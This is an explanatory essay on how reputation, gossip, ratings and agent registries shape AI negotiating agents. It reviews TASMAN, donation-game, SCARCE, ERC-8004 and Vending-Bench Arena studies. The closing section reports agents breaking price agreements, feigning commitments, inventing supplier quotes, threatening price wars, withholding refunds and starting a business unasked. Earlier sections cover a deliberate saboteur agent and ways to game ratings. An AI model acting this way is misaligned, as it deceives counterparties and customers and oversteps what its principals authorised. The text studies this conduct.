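People also change how they bargain after a bad deal. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015) found that an earlier profitable or unprofitable exchange changed how people felt about their counterpart, how much they cared about the other side's results and what they first offered in a later negotiation over several issues. The paper describes a motive to settle scores. A company that wants to know whether its agent is causing problems for later deals could therefore look at suppliers' first offers in the next round, which would change well before any supplier stopped bidding.

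The loss is harder to notice when a counterparty withholds information. In the machine sale, quick delivery raised the surplus from 40 to 50. A buyer who distrusts the seller may hide his hurry, since she could charge him for it, and then neither thinks of trading quick delivery for a higher price. If they would otherwise have split the 50 evenly, each loses 5. A seller who held out for 95 last year made 35, which is 10 more than the 25 she would have got from an even split with delivery. Losing 5 on each of the next two deals cancels that gain, but her records would show only two ordinary sales at 80.

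### Negotiators known to be tough

Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, tested the effect of a tough reputation separately from tough conduct. They paired relatively inexperienced negotiators at random with more experienced ones and had them negotiate by email. They told half the novices beforehand that their counterpart was an expert at claiming value. They had invented this reputation, so any difference between the groups began with what the novices believed.

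Novices who had heard about the reputation were more suspicious of their counterpart's intentions. They used more tactics for claiming value and fewer for creating it, and the pairs achieved lower joint gains. In the other group, the experienced negotiators used their skill to win more for themselves, but those with the false reputation lost that advantage.

These results do not fit well with the theories in the previous section, where a small suspicion of toughness makes others give in sooner, because the novices resisted more. One reason may be that they had heard the counterpart was good at claiming value, which would put them on guard. The theories concern a party that never concedes, so others have reason to stop trying. The negotiation also left room to create value, so defensive behaviour could shrink the total. That risk is smaller in a sale where only the price is negotiable.

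The experiment covers one negotiation, and the novices had no experience of their own to weigh against what they had heard. A supplier that has dealt with a buyer's agent for five years knows how it behaves. Still, the experiment shows that a tough reputation can hurt a negotiator who hasn't bargained hard, and so hasn't made the gains that might have outweighed the harm.

### When people face an AI agent

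People may judge the same conduct differently when it comes from software. Researchers have long had people negotiate with programs, on platforms such as Mell and Gratch's IAGO (2016), but Fu and colleagues found few experiments with agents based on language models. In their own study, people made lower offers to an AI agent than to another person.

Some of the studies that Fu and colleagues review suggest that people respond less favorably to AI negotiators than to human ones. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse. Participants rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI than from a person. Sondern and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine negotiating the terms of a job. Participants expected to trust an AI counterpart less and to feel worse afterwards, and giving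 the AI a face did not help. A low offer that sellers accept from a company's human buyers may therefore be rejected when its AI agent makes it.

Other evidence favours the agent. In experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), people made smaller adjustments to their counteroffers when they faced an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. An extreme opening offer might therefore work better from an agent. But once a supplier learns that the agent always asks for 10% off, it has reason to give less weight to every offer the agent makes.

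Whether leaving counterparties unhappy hurts an agent later depends on what they remember, and the agents in the MIT competition had no memory of earlier negotiations.

### Twenty negotiations between AI agents

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave AI agents a limited memory and followed them through twenty successive negotiations in a set-up called TASMAN. Five parties, each played by a language model, negotiate over a project. In one example, a delivery company negotiates its plan for small freight depots in Chicago with the city's transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. The parties have to settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages.

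Each party has a reservation value and private scores for the options, which add up to at most 100. The delivery company, for example, gets 44 points from its favourite option on noise and environmental controls and 27 from the next best. It needs at least 62 points in total. The parties take turns proposing a package, and the rest vote. A package passes if four of the five parties accept it, counting the proposer. If there is no deal after 15 rounds, each party gets only its reservation value.

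One party, the aviation board in this example, is a saboteur. It pretends to have ordinary interests but wants the talks to fail. A deal survives one rejection, so the saboteur can block it only if at least one honest party also votes against it.

Hard bargainers are likely to supply that vote. In the main version of the game, two of the four honest parties are hard bargainers, with instructions to reject a package that barely improves on their reservation value unless they have good evidence that the others will give no more. The other two are pragmatic and accept any package that clears their reservation value and meets a main priority. A second version, with different scores, has one hard bargainer and three pragmatic parties. The hard bargainers want a deal and don't lie about that, but when they reject an offer, they look much like the saboteur.

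The agents can't reread earlier negotiations. Each keeps only a trust score for every other party, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. This is an extreme version of a buyer who has forgotten the messages but kept an impression. What counts as bad behaviour therefore depends on how the score is calculated.

### Three ways of keeping a record

The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, divides the work between the model and a fixed formula. After each game, the model reads the transcript and counts good and bad events for each counterparty. Good events include accepting an offer that meets the party's own stated conditions, keeping a commitment and making a compromise that another party acknowledges. Bad events are breaking a commitment and raising a new objection without explanation after the others have dealt with the old one. Holding firm or rejecting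 an offer does not by itself count as good or bad.

The formula turns the counts into shares, so that each game adds one unit of evidence in total. It multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9, so that old conduct gradually fades, and then adds the new. If *g* is the accumulated good evidence and *b* the bad, then

trust = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

Trust is 1/2 when there is no evidence. Suppose an agent reports three good events and one bad one in the first game, two bad ones in the second, and no events in the third.

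| After game | Events reported | *g* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 good, 1 bad | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 2 bad | 0.675 | 1.225 | 0.429 |
| 3 | None | 0.608 | 1.103 | 0.433 |

In the second game, *g* falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and *b* becomes 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225. In the third, both shrink a little and trust drifts back towards 0.5, so the agent slowly forgives if nothing else happens.

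Under the formula, a party with a good record also stays trusted for a while after it starts behaving badly. After ten good games, its trust score is 0.88. If it then behaves badly in every game, the score falls to 0.77, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.54, and drops below 0.5 only after the fifth bad game. A party that starts with ten bad games needs just as long to rise above 0.5. Because old evidence fades, the score stays between 0.08 and 0.92.

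How fast agents should forget old evidence is a matter of judgement, so Sarker and colleagues recalculated the scores with other rates. They checked how often each honest party trusted the saboteur less than it trusted anyone else. This happened in 91.0% of assessments when old evidence kept 90% of its weight after each game, 89.8% when agents never forgot anything, and 86.5% when they halved the weight of old evidence after each game.

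In the second method, the model scores every counterparty on a fixed rubric of five measures. Three are how often the party cast one of the votes that narrowly defeated a deal, how often it rejected a package that most others liked, and how often its proposals failed by the smallest possible margin. The other two are how much support its proposals got and whether its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The model chooses the weight of each measure. The new trust score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the score from the latest game. For example, a party with a trust score of 0.5 that scores 0.2 in the next game drops to 0.41.

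The third method has the same updating rule but lets the model choose its own criteria. Models mostly rewarded parties for being consistent with their stated priorities and willing to compromise, which together made up about three quarters of the weight. Obstruction got at most 3.3%. Around 30% of the weight moved to different criteria from one game to the next. A counterparty would find it hard to know which behaviour such an agent will hold against it.

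Models sometimes mistook shared interests for trustworthiness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 10.8% of the weight to whether a counterparty's interests matched its own when it had no advice on how to use its scores, and 4.6% when it did.

### Telling a hard bargainer from a saboteur

The detailed results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, neither of which is among the strongest models of 2026. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, honest agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy party in at least 82.5% of assessments, whichever of the three methods they used. Averaged over all twenty games, Gemini did best with its own criteria (about 98%) and worst with the rubric (74% to 77%). Grok did best with the rubric (95% to 97%) and worst with its own criteria (75% to 89%). The beta system came second for both, at 89% or more.

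The most important result here for a hard bargainer is that Gemini, when using the rubric, often distrusted honest hard bargainers. Only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from distrusted parties concerned the saboteur, and most of the rest concerned these honest bargainers. With every other combination of model and method, at least 69% of such votes concerned the saboteur.

The rubric makes this mistake easy because four of its five measures depend on how votes turned out. A party that often rejects reasonable packages will score badly on several of them, whatever its reasons. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that an honest rejection and a strategic one can receive the same score for blame. But the rubric can't fully explain the mistake, since Grok used it accurately even though Grok's hard bargainers rejected acceptable packages at least as often as Gemini's. Each model chose its own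 weights and did its own arithmetic, so Gemini may have chosen poor weights or miscalculated.

The beta system avoids much of the problem by not counting firmness against anyone. It distinguished the saboteur mainly by raising trust in the honest parties to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur stayed near its starting score. Under these rules, a hard bargainer can build a good record if it says what it wants and accepts when it gets it, but not if it keeps finding new objections.

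When models chose their own criteria, hard bargainers often trusted the saboteur more than pragmatic parties did. For Grok with advice on using its scores, trust averaged 0.56 among hard bargainers and 0.31 among pragmatic parties. This is possibly because, in their private notes, hard bargainers often took steady rejections as a sign of reliability, while pragmatic parties took them as unwillingness to cooperate. A company with a tough agent may therefore think better of a tough counterparty than other companies do. However, the same organisations always played the hard bargainers, so their other interests may also have affected their judgements.

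### How distrust affects votes

Like wary people, agents with trust scores were less likely to accept good offers from parties they distrusted. Sarker and colleagues found that, among packages better for the voter than no deal, agents accepted between 46% and 58% from proposers they trusted and between 19% and 42% from those they didn't. The gap ranged from 9 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model, the method and the instructions. One agent privately dismissed an offer from a distrusted party as "a lowball lure" although it was worth accepting.

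Part of the gap may reflect the offers themselves. A saboteur has no reason to propose a generous package, so its proposals could have been worse even when they were acceptable. But agents also wrote about the proposer in their notes far more often when they had a score for it. They discussed the proposer's credibility in about 2% of votes without scores, whereas with scores Grok judged the proposer in more than 90% of votes and Gemini in 20% to 63%.

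Proposers also learned to do without the party they distrusted. A package needs only four votes, so they could write it for the others and ignore the saboteur. Of the proposals that the researchers classified, at most 13% did this without trust scores, compared with 41% to 52% when proposers had scores and advice on using them. The same could happen to an honest hard bargainer that everyone expects to vote no. The others would stop making concessions to win its vote, and it could end up with less than if it had been easier to please. In a market, suppliers might similarly stop inviting such a buyer into joint projects.

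Good judgement about others did not automatically lead to more deals. As the table shows, in the version with one hard bargainer, Grok's agents reached agreement in 45.5% of games without trust scores.

| How agents calculated trust | Scores only | Scores and advice on using them |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 68.5% |

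Without advice, no set of scores significantly raised agreement. When agents also received advice, the beta system and Grok's own criteria each raised agreement by 23 points. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, and its agreement rate hardly changed in the version with two hard bargainers.

The advice might have helped just by telling agents to think about their counterparties, so Sarker and colleagues also gave it to agents with uninformative scores. Grok reached agreement in 49.0% of games when every score stayed at 0.5 and in 55.5% when scores were random. Neither rate was significantly higher than with no scores. Real scores based on Grok's own criteria beat random ones by 13 points, a significant difference, so the information matters. But random scores seemed to add 10 points over no scores, so better memory may not explain the whole 23-point gain from real ones.

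In another test, agents received the trust scores from the runs without advice, along with the advice. In the version with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 17 to 31 points. The agents could already tell whom to distrust but needed advice on how to respond.

Many games failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both voted against a package that every honest party could have accepted. This happened in about 90% of the failed games for Gemini agents with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48% for Grok. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but in under 1% of cases it noticed that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur would vote no anyway. In one game, a hard bargainer that trusted the proposer refused 77 points because it hoped for 92.

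The hard bargainer's chance of getting 92 was lower than it estimated. In negotiations with several parties, a hard bargainer needs to account for who else might vote no, as well as whether the proposer will make a better offer. In this setting, advice on using trust reduced the share of good packages that Grok's hard bargainers rejected by 3 to 9 points.

### How far the results carry over

Some of the damage depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in about 95% of games with two hard bargainers and no trust scores. Their hard bargainers turned down fewer acceptable packages than Gemini's or Grok's did. The same instruction to be tough can prevent many deals with one model and very few with another. This is a reason to test an agent on the model it will run on.

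The scoring in the main version also made holding firm a disadvantage. To reach the best package acceptable to all honest parties, a hard bargainer had to give up about 17 points from its ideal result, while a pragmatic party had to give up only 0.2, so almost every deal depended on the hard bargainers giving way. They would have more room to hold out in a negotiation where both sides had to concede.

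Initial trust had little effect on deals. Sarker and colleagues started some of Grok's agents with a trust of 0.1 in everybody and others with 0.9. The suspicious agents picked out the saboteur 14 points more often, but the two groups reached about the same number of agreements and earned similar amounts. With twenty games ahead, agents could correct a bad first guess, but a supplier that negotiates once a year would need much longer to do so.

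TASMAN varied how agents formed and used trust, but not how hard any one agent bargained over time. The hard bargainers kept the same instructions through all twenty games, and the main results average the earnings of all the honest parties, so they can't show whether a hard bargainer earned more than it would have by being pragmatic, or whether its advantage shrank as the others got to know it. The parties also had to come back for every game, so they couldn't respond by leaving, which accounted for most of the effect in the exit calculation.

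A direct test would give the same agent hard instructions in half the sequences and mild ones in the other half, keep its scores and counterparties the same, and track its earnings from game to game. Counterparties could also refuse to invite it back. If the agent earned more under hard instructions at first but less later, a company could estimate roughly how many deals it takes before hard bargaining stops earning more than mild bargaining. Switching the agent from hard to mild halfway through would show how long counterparties keep responding to its earlier hard bargaining.

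## How reputation reaches third parties

A hard bargainer that never meets the same counterparty twice doesn't risk retaliation, but it can still lose business if past counterparties talk to potential ones. The hard agent in the earlier example averages 52 per negotiation and the fair agent 47.5. Suppose that for every ten suppliers the hard agent negotiates with, one other supplier hears about it and stays away. Out of eleven possible negotiations, the hard agent holds ten and earns 520 on average, while the fair agent holds all eleven and earns 522.5. Hard bargaining therefore loses its advantage once word of mouth puts off about one supplier in eleven.

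News of someone's conduct can spread through gossip, which mixes facts with the speaker's opinion, or through ratings, which reduce that opinion to a number anyone can look up. Public records, such as court judgments, list what a party did whether or not anyone objected. News of hard bargaining can help or hurt the bargainer, depending on how third parties judge it. For example, some suppliers will concede sooner if they hear that a buyer never gives in.

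### Why it matters whom an act was aimed at

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. In their donation game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which players alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice. A donor who helps loses *c* now. If others reward it for helping, it receives *b* in the next round, which is worth δ*b* today. Helping is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least *c*/*b*. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 10, a δ of 0.2 is enough.

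This works only if later partners learn what the donor did. If only the recipient knows, they can't reward the donor, so a self-interested donor never helps. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can give donors a reason to help under the same condition on δ, for instance when recipients report truthfully and later donors act on the reports. But if everyone ignores the gossip, no donor has a reason to help.

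The simplest way to keep a record is an image score, which rises by one whenever a player helps and falls by one whenever it refuses. The score doesn't account for who the other player was. Suppose a trucker refuses to work for a shipper that has cheated three other truckers. His score falls as much as if he had refused an honest shipper, and other firms may then refuse to deal with him. Truckers who care about their scores will therefore keep working for the cheat. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules of judgement, known as the leading eight, that can sustain cooperation by also taking the recipient's reputation into account. The table compares the two approaches for a trucker in good standing.

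| What the trucker does | Image score | Rule that considers the shipper's record |
|---|---|---|
| Works for an honest shipper | Rises | Good |
| Refuses an honest shipper | Falls | Bad |
| Works for a cheat | Rises | Bad under some rules |
| Refuses a cheat | Falls | Good |

A buyer that insists on 15% below a supplier's quote may be greedy, or it may know that this supplier pads every quote by 20%. A third party who hears only about the demand will blame the buyer in both cases. To judge the buyer fairly, the third party would also need to know the supplier's record, and that record may come from people who judged the supplier without knowing the other side's record.

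### Gossip among language models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could build this kind of cooperation themselves. They told each agent to maximise its own long-term gains in a donation game with no fixed end. In one version, the recipient posted a public message about the donor after every round, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors helped.

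| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip made a large difference for all eight models, though Zhu and colleagues ran each one only five times, and the results for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini varied a lot between runs. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The four that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models responded to incentives more closely than the others. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, whereas some of the chat models kept helping. A reasoning model that bargains fairly because word might spread could therefore start bargaining hard once its principal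 tells it that the business is about to close.

The agents also coped with some dishonest gossip. In one test, two attackers never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the other agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping players who had refused them. A supplier that had never dealt with a buyer couldn't check gossip about it this way.

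When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a full message, a single digit can't show that a donor refused because the recipient was a cheat.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, found a much smaller role for gossip. They built RepuNet, a system for groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some agents started out favouring the group and others favouring themselves. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short description of the other, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep it as a partner. It could also gossip about the other agent if it was pleased or displeased, and listeners then updated their own scores.

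The agents faced three situations. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In another, they chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for each of them but good for everyone. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment, the investor's money doubled, and the trustee then kept or broke the agreement. Ren and colleagues also tested the system with some parts removed. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs.

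| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip caused a drop of only two to four percentage points, while removing the stored reputations caused a drop of 47 to 72. Gossip probably mattered less than in the donation game because RepuNet's agents could meet the same partners again and choose whom to keep, so they learned most of what they needed from their own experience. A manufacturer with 20 regular suppliers is in a similar position. A retailer that deals once with each of several thousand small firms is closer to the donation game, where agents can judge strangers only by gossip.

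About 90% of the gossip in the energy programme was positive, and agents that others discussed more often had better reputations. If negotiating agents gossip in the same way, a hard bargainer's bad reputation will spread slowly, and the main warning sign will be a lack of recommendations. But this pattern may be specific to GPT-4o mini. In the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused to help, while chat models tended to comment neutrally.

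Neither experiment tested hard bargaining itself. In RepuNet's investment scenario, a trustee who proposed a stingy division and kept to it honoured the agreement. The results show that reputation can discourage exploitation and broken promises, but agents might well not tell others that someone drove a hard but honest bargain.

### Agents that bring up their own reputation

In these experiments the researchers gave agents a system for judging one another. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) instead examined whether agents care about their reputation when nobody has set up such a system. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, usually within 25 minutes, but they shared a single machine and couldn't run anything on it without a time slot. To get a slot, they bid credits from a limited budget, argued their case, sent private messages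 and voted on the order. They worked through up to four programs in a row, keeping memories of what had happened before.

The agents had instructions to treat the bids as the main criterion, yet some also made deals, returned favours and thought about how others would see them later. Three language models classified each round of talks, and the table gives the share in which agents showed concern for their reputation.

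| Model | Rounds with concern for reputation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1% |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b | None |

GLM-5.3's figure fell from 6% to zero when its agents could not remember earlier rounds, and its deals and favours also disappeared. This makes sense because an agent has little reason to protect its reputation among parties that will forget what it did.

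Some agents gave up an immediate advantage to keep an earlier promise. One reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another kept its promise about how to vote and called this the right move for its reputation, but it also expected the combined votes to leave it in third place anyway. It described its reasoning as "slightly sneaky but honest". Agents that talk about reputation may therefore be looking for ways to keep a good name while giving up little, as people do.

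A good reputation with one party can also harm a third party. Agents using three of the models favoured an ally for a slot in 2% to 6% of rounds, although others had similar claims. A supplier outside such an alliance could lose business without having done anything wrong. Many of the alliances broke down late in a run and gave way to bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the alliances helped or harmed the group.

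### What ratings are worth, and what they miss

Buyers pay more to sellers with good ratings. In a field experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller offer matching batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under the established name. A premium of that size would be worth about 6 on the machine that the workshop owner sells for 80. Holding out for 95 gains her 15 once, so she would be worse off if it cost her the premium on her next three sales.

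But a hard bargain may never show up in her rating. A marketplace that counts completed sales gives her the same credit for selling at 95 as at 80. If only customers who bought something can rate her, her rating won't reflect the buyers she drove away. The hard agent in the running example fails to reach a deal in one negotiation out of five, and a record of completed deals would omit those failures.

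Customers who did buy may not know how good a deal they got, just as participants in Project Deal seemed not to notice when a weaker agent represented them. A buyer who paid 95 for the machine knows he saved 5 compared with buying elsewhere and may leave a five-star review.

Raters can also be too harsh because, as Sarker and colleagues point out, firmness can look like sabotage. In their experiment, each agent kept its own trust scores, so a mistake influenced only the agent that made it. A public rating passes the mistake on to people who never saw the negotiation and can't check it.

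Many raters also have reasons not to be honest. A small supplier that gives a large customer one star risks getting a bad rating in return or losing its next order. It will probably say nothing or give a polite rating, so the customer's record will look better than its conduct. Rivals may post false complaints, and friends may trade praise, as the two attackers did in the donation game. A hard bargainer's rating may therefore be too low because someone holds a grudge, or too high because raters fear retaliation.

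### Taking a new name

A party with a bad reputation can sometimes escape it by coming back under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when new names are easy to get, as they often are online. They found that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have earned a good reputation.

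Suppose a trader can gain 20 by cheating someone and then return under a new name. If everyone treats strangers as well as established traders, it can do this repeatedly. Now suppose established traders give every newcomer worse terms, which reduce its gains by 10 on each of its first three deals. A cheater that returns under a new name then loses 30, more than it gained by cheating, but every honest newcomer also loses 30. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation, so when traders can easily change names, a community can't avoid this loss by designing better rules of conduct.

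The dues have to exceed what a party can gain before its bad reputation spreads. The hard agent gains 4.5 per negotiation, so dues of 30 would deter it from changing its name after every deal. If it can negotiate with ten suppliers before word spreads, however, it gains 45, which is more than the dues for a new name. Newcomers therefore have to pay more when reputation spreads more slowly.

Paying dues feels to a newcomer much like facing a hard bargainer. An established buyer that asks a new supplier for a large discount may be protecting itself against a possible cheat, or it may be using its stronger bargaining position. The supplier can't easily tell which, and may resent the demand either way if it has done nothing wrong.

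Making names more expensive or permanent would reduce the need for dues. The lecture slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* list two ways to do this. One is to charge for each new name, which deters cheats from switching but also keeps out honest people who can't afford the fee. The other is to let people commit to a single name, so that others can trust a newcomer who has given up the option of starting again.

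A software agent can change its name in seconds, whereas suppliers with a grievance would still recognise a renamed Walmart by its warehouses and orders. Whether a new name lets the agent escape its reputation depends on what suppliers think they are negotiating with.

### Whose reputation an AI agent carries

A supplier might blame the copy of the program it talked to. That copy may exist for only one negotiation, so the copy's reputation can't affect later deals unless it attaches to something that lasts longer.

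The principal is the most natural party to hold the reputation, because it collects the gains from hard bargaining, can change the agent's instructions, and usually signs the contract. But its past record may describe an agent that it no longer uses. If a company replaces a harsh agent with a mild one, suppliers will stay defensive for some time. A company that switches from a mild agent to a harsh one can keep benefiting from its good reputation until suppliers notice the change.

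A supplier could also learn something about an agent from its underlying model. In both of Anthropic's markets, the choice of model affected results more than the principal's instructions did. But every agent in the MIT competition ran on the same model, and some still agreed on the price of a chair more than twice as often as others. A supplier that judged those agents by their model alone would have missed this difference.

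The developer decides how the model behaves when instructions leave room for choice, and it can change that behaviour for all its customers at once. An update can therefore make an agent's record out of date even if the agent's name, principal and instructions stay the same.

If many principals use one model and suppliers can't tell their agents apart, the principals share a reputation. Suppose 200 companies use the same model. One tells its agent to bargain hard and earns an extra 4.5 per deal, but suppliers respond by making slightly worse offers to all 200, which costs the companies 20 in total. The hard bargainer's share of that cost is only 0.1, so it comes out 4.4 ahead, while the other 199 lose a total of 19.9. If all 200 bargain hard, each gains 4.5 but loses 20. No company would have a reason to stop on its own, since its restraint would mostly benefit the others.

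The developer has more reason to care about the combined effect of its customers' bargaining, because a model is hard to sell if suppliers refuse to deal with it. It could limit how aggressively any customer's agent bargains. But its customers are buyers who want savings, so the developer may be slow to impose limits that a competitor doesn't.

When customers' agents share a model, a supplier that negotiates with 50 of them can also learn how the model concedes far faster than it could from one customer, and may work out when an agent is likely to back down from a refusal. A new company can benefit from the model's reputation and avoid some of the worse terms that a newcomer would otherwise have to accept. Both effects weaken if suppliers can see which principal each agent represents and keep a separate record for each principal.

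### What agent registries record

Developers have begun to build public registries that give agents lasting names and ratings. The largest attempt to date is *ERC-8004*, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it because agents could use existing communication methods to learn what another agent offers, but not whether to trust it. It has an identity registry for names, a reputation registry for feedback and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

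The rules on who may give feedback have changed since then. In the original draft of August 2025, an agent that accepted a task also authorised its client to rate the work. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this requirement and set a rating scale from 0 to 100. Authorisation makes fake ratings harder, though according to the draft people could still pose as many clients at once. A hard bargainer could also refuse to authorise a client likely to complain. And since agents give authorisation when they accept a task, a party that walked away from the negotiation would never receive it.

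The version that went live in January 2026 dropped the requirement. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can now rate the agent, with almost any number and without proving they ever dealt with it, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May 2026.

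One study found 173,473 registered agents, most of which were only placeholders. Just 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one declared service. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a hard bargainer can discard an identity with a bad reputation and could also buy one with a good reputation.

The registered identity contains little information about how an agent will behave. One developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that it omits the agent's language model, which can greatly change how the agent acts. Another contributor noted that the standard has no way to check that a running agent follows its published description. An owner could therefore build up good ratings with a mild agent and then replace it with an aggressive one under the same name.

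Ratings are hard to compare. Some raters score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures. An agent that charges more for the same work brings in more revenue, so averaging these figures with customer ratings would make high prices look like good service.

The registry can return a plain average of an agent's ratings, which makes manipulation easy. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

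(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 prevents this but doesn't stop people from adding several perfect scores. The number needed to lift an average to τ is *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ), rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80, for example, needs four perfect scores to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

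A rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70. Both sums are small, but a fake rating costs no more when the contract at stake is larger. Before a large deal, a hard bargainer could repair its reputation, or a rival could ruin it, for less than a dollar.

Much of the feedback already looks coordinated. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged groups of reviewers with the same original funder. The table shows how many they flagged and how many rated agents would have no ratings left without these reviewers.

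| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A shared funder doesn't prove fraud, since a company might fund accounts for several employees who give honest ratings. But Xiong and colleagues also saw large groups of reviewers moving from agent to agent and giving the same scores and labels, which is hard to explain as independent opinion. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task.

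The registries contain even less about how agents treat one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, finds that feedback between agents is rare. The validation registry, which might provide more reliable evidence, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May 2026. It is meant to check whether an agent did its work properly, so even once it is running, it may show that a supplier delivered the goods but not how hard the two sides bargained over the price.

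Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, limits on each funder's influence, and a cost of rating that rises with the value at stake. They also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task. This requirement would remove most fake ratings, but it could again exclude parties that walked away without a deal, who may know the most about a hard bargainer. To include them, a registry would have to record each negotiation when it begins.

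## Deception and broken agreements in long-running simulations

If bad conduct eventually hurts the agent responsible, the harm should appear in simulations that last long enough for others to notice and respond. One of the longest is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. A language model runs a vending machine, starting with $500, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, haggles over their prices, stocks the machine and answers complaints. Andon Labs also runs a version called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models compete at the same location and can email one another.

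### Three vending machines on one street

In July 2026 Andon Labs published the results of six Arena games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the machines stood close together on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. The models wrote to each other under human names, and each knew its rivals were AI agents but not which ones. They could complain to management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

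Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15. A bottle cost the operators $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus cut its price to $2.14. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

Over the six games, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus proposed or joined a price cartel in every game, and promised to respect minimum prices while planning to undercut them on its most profitable goods. TechFeed reports that Opus said nothing for a week after abandoning an agreement with Kimi, and both of Kimi's rivals undercut Kimi in the meantime. Opus also started a wholesale business without being asked. It offered its rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.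 When dealing with its own suppliers, it made up cheaper offers from their competitors. It didn't lie directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored some who were entitled to refunds.

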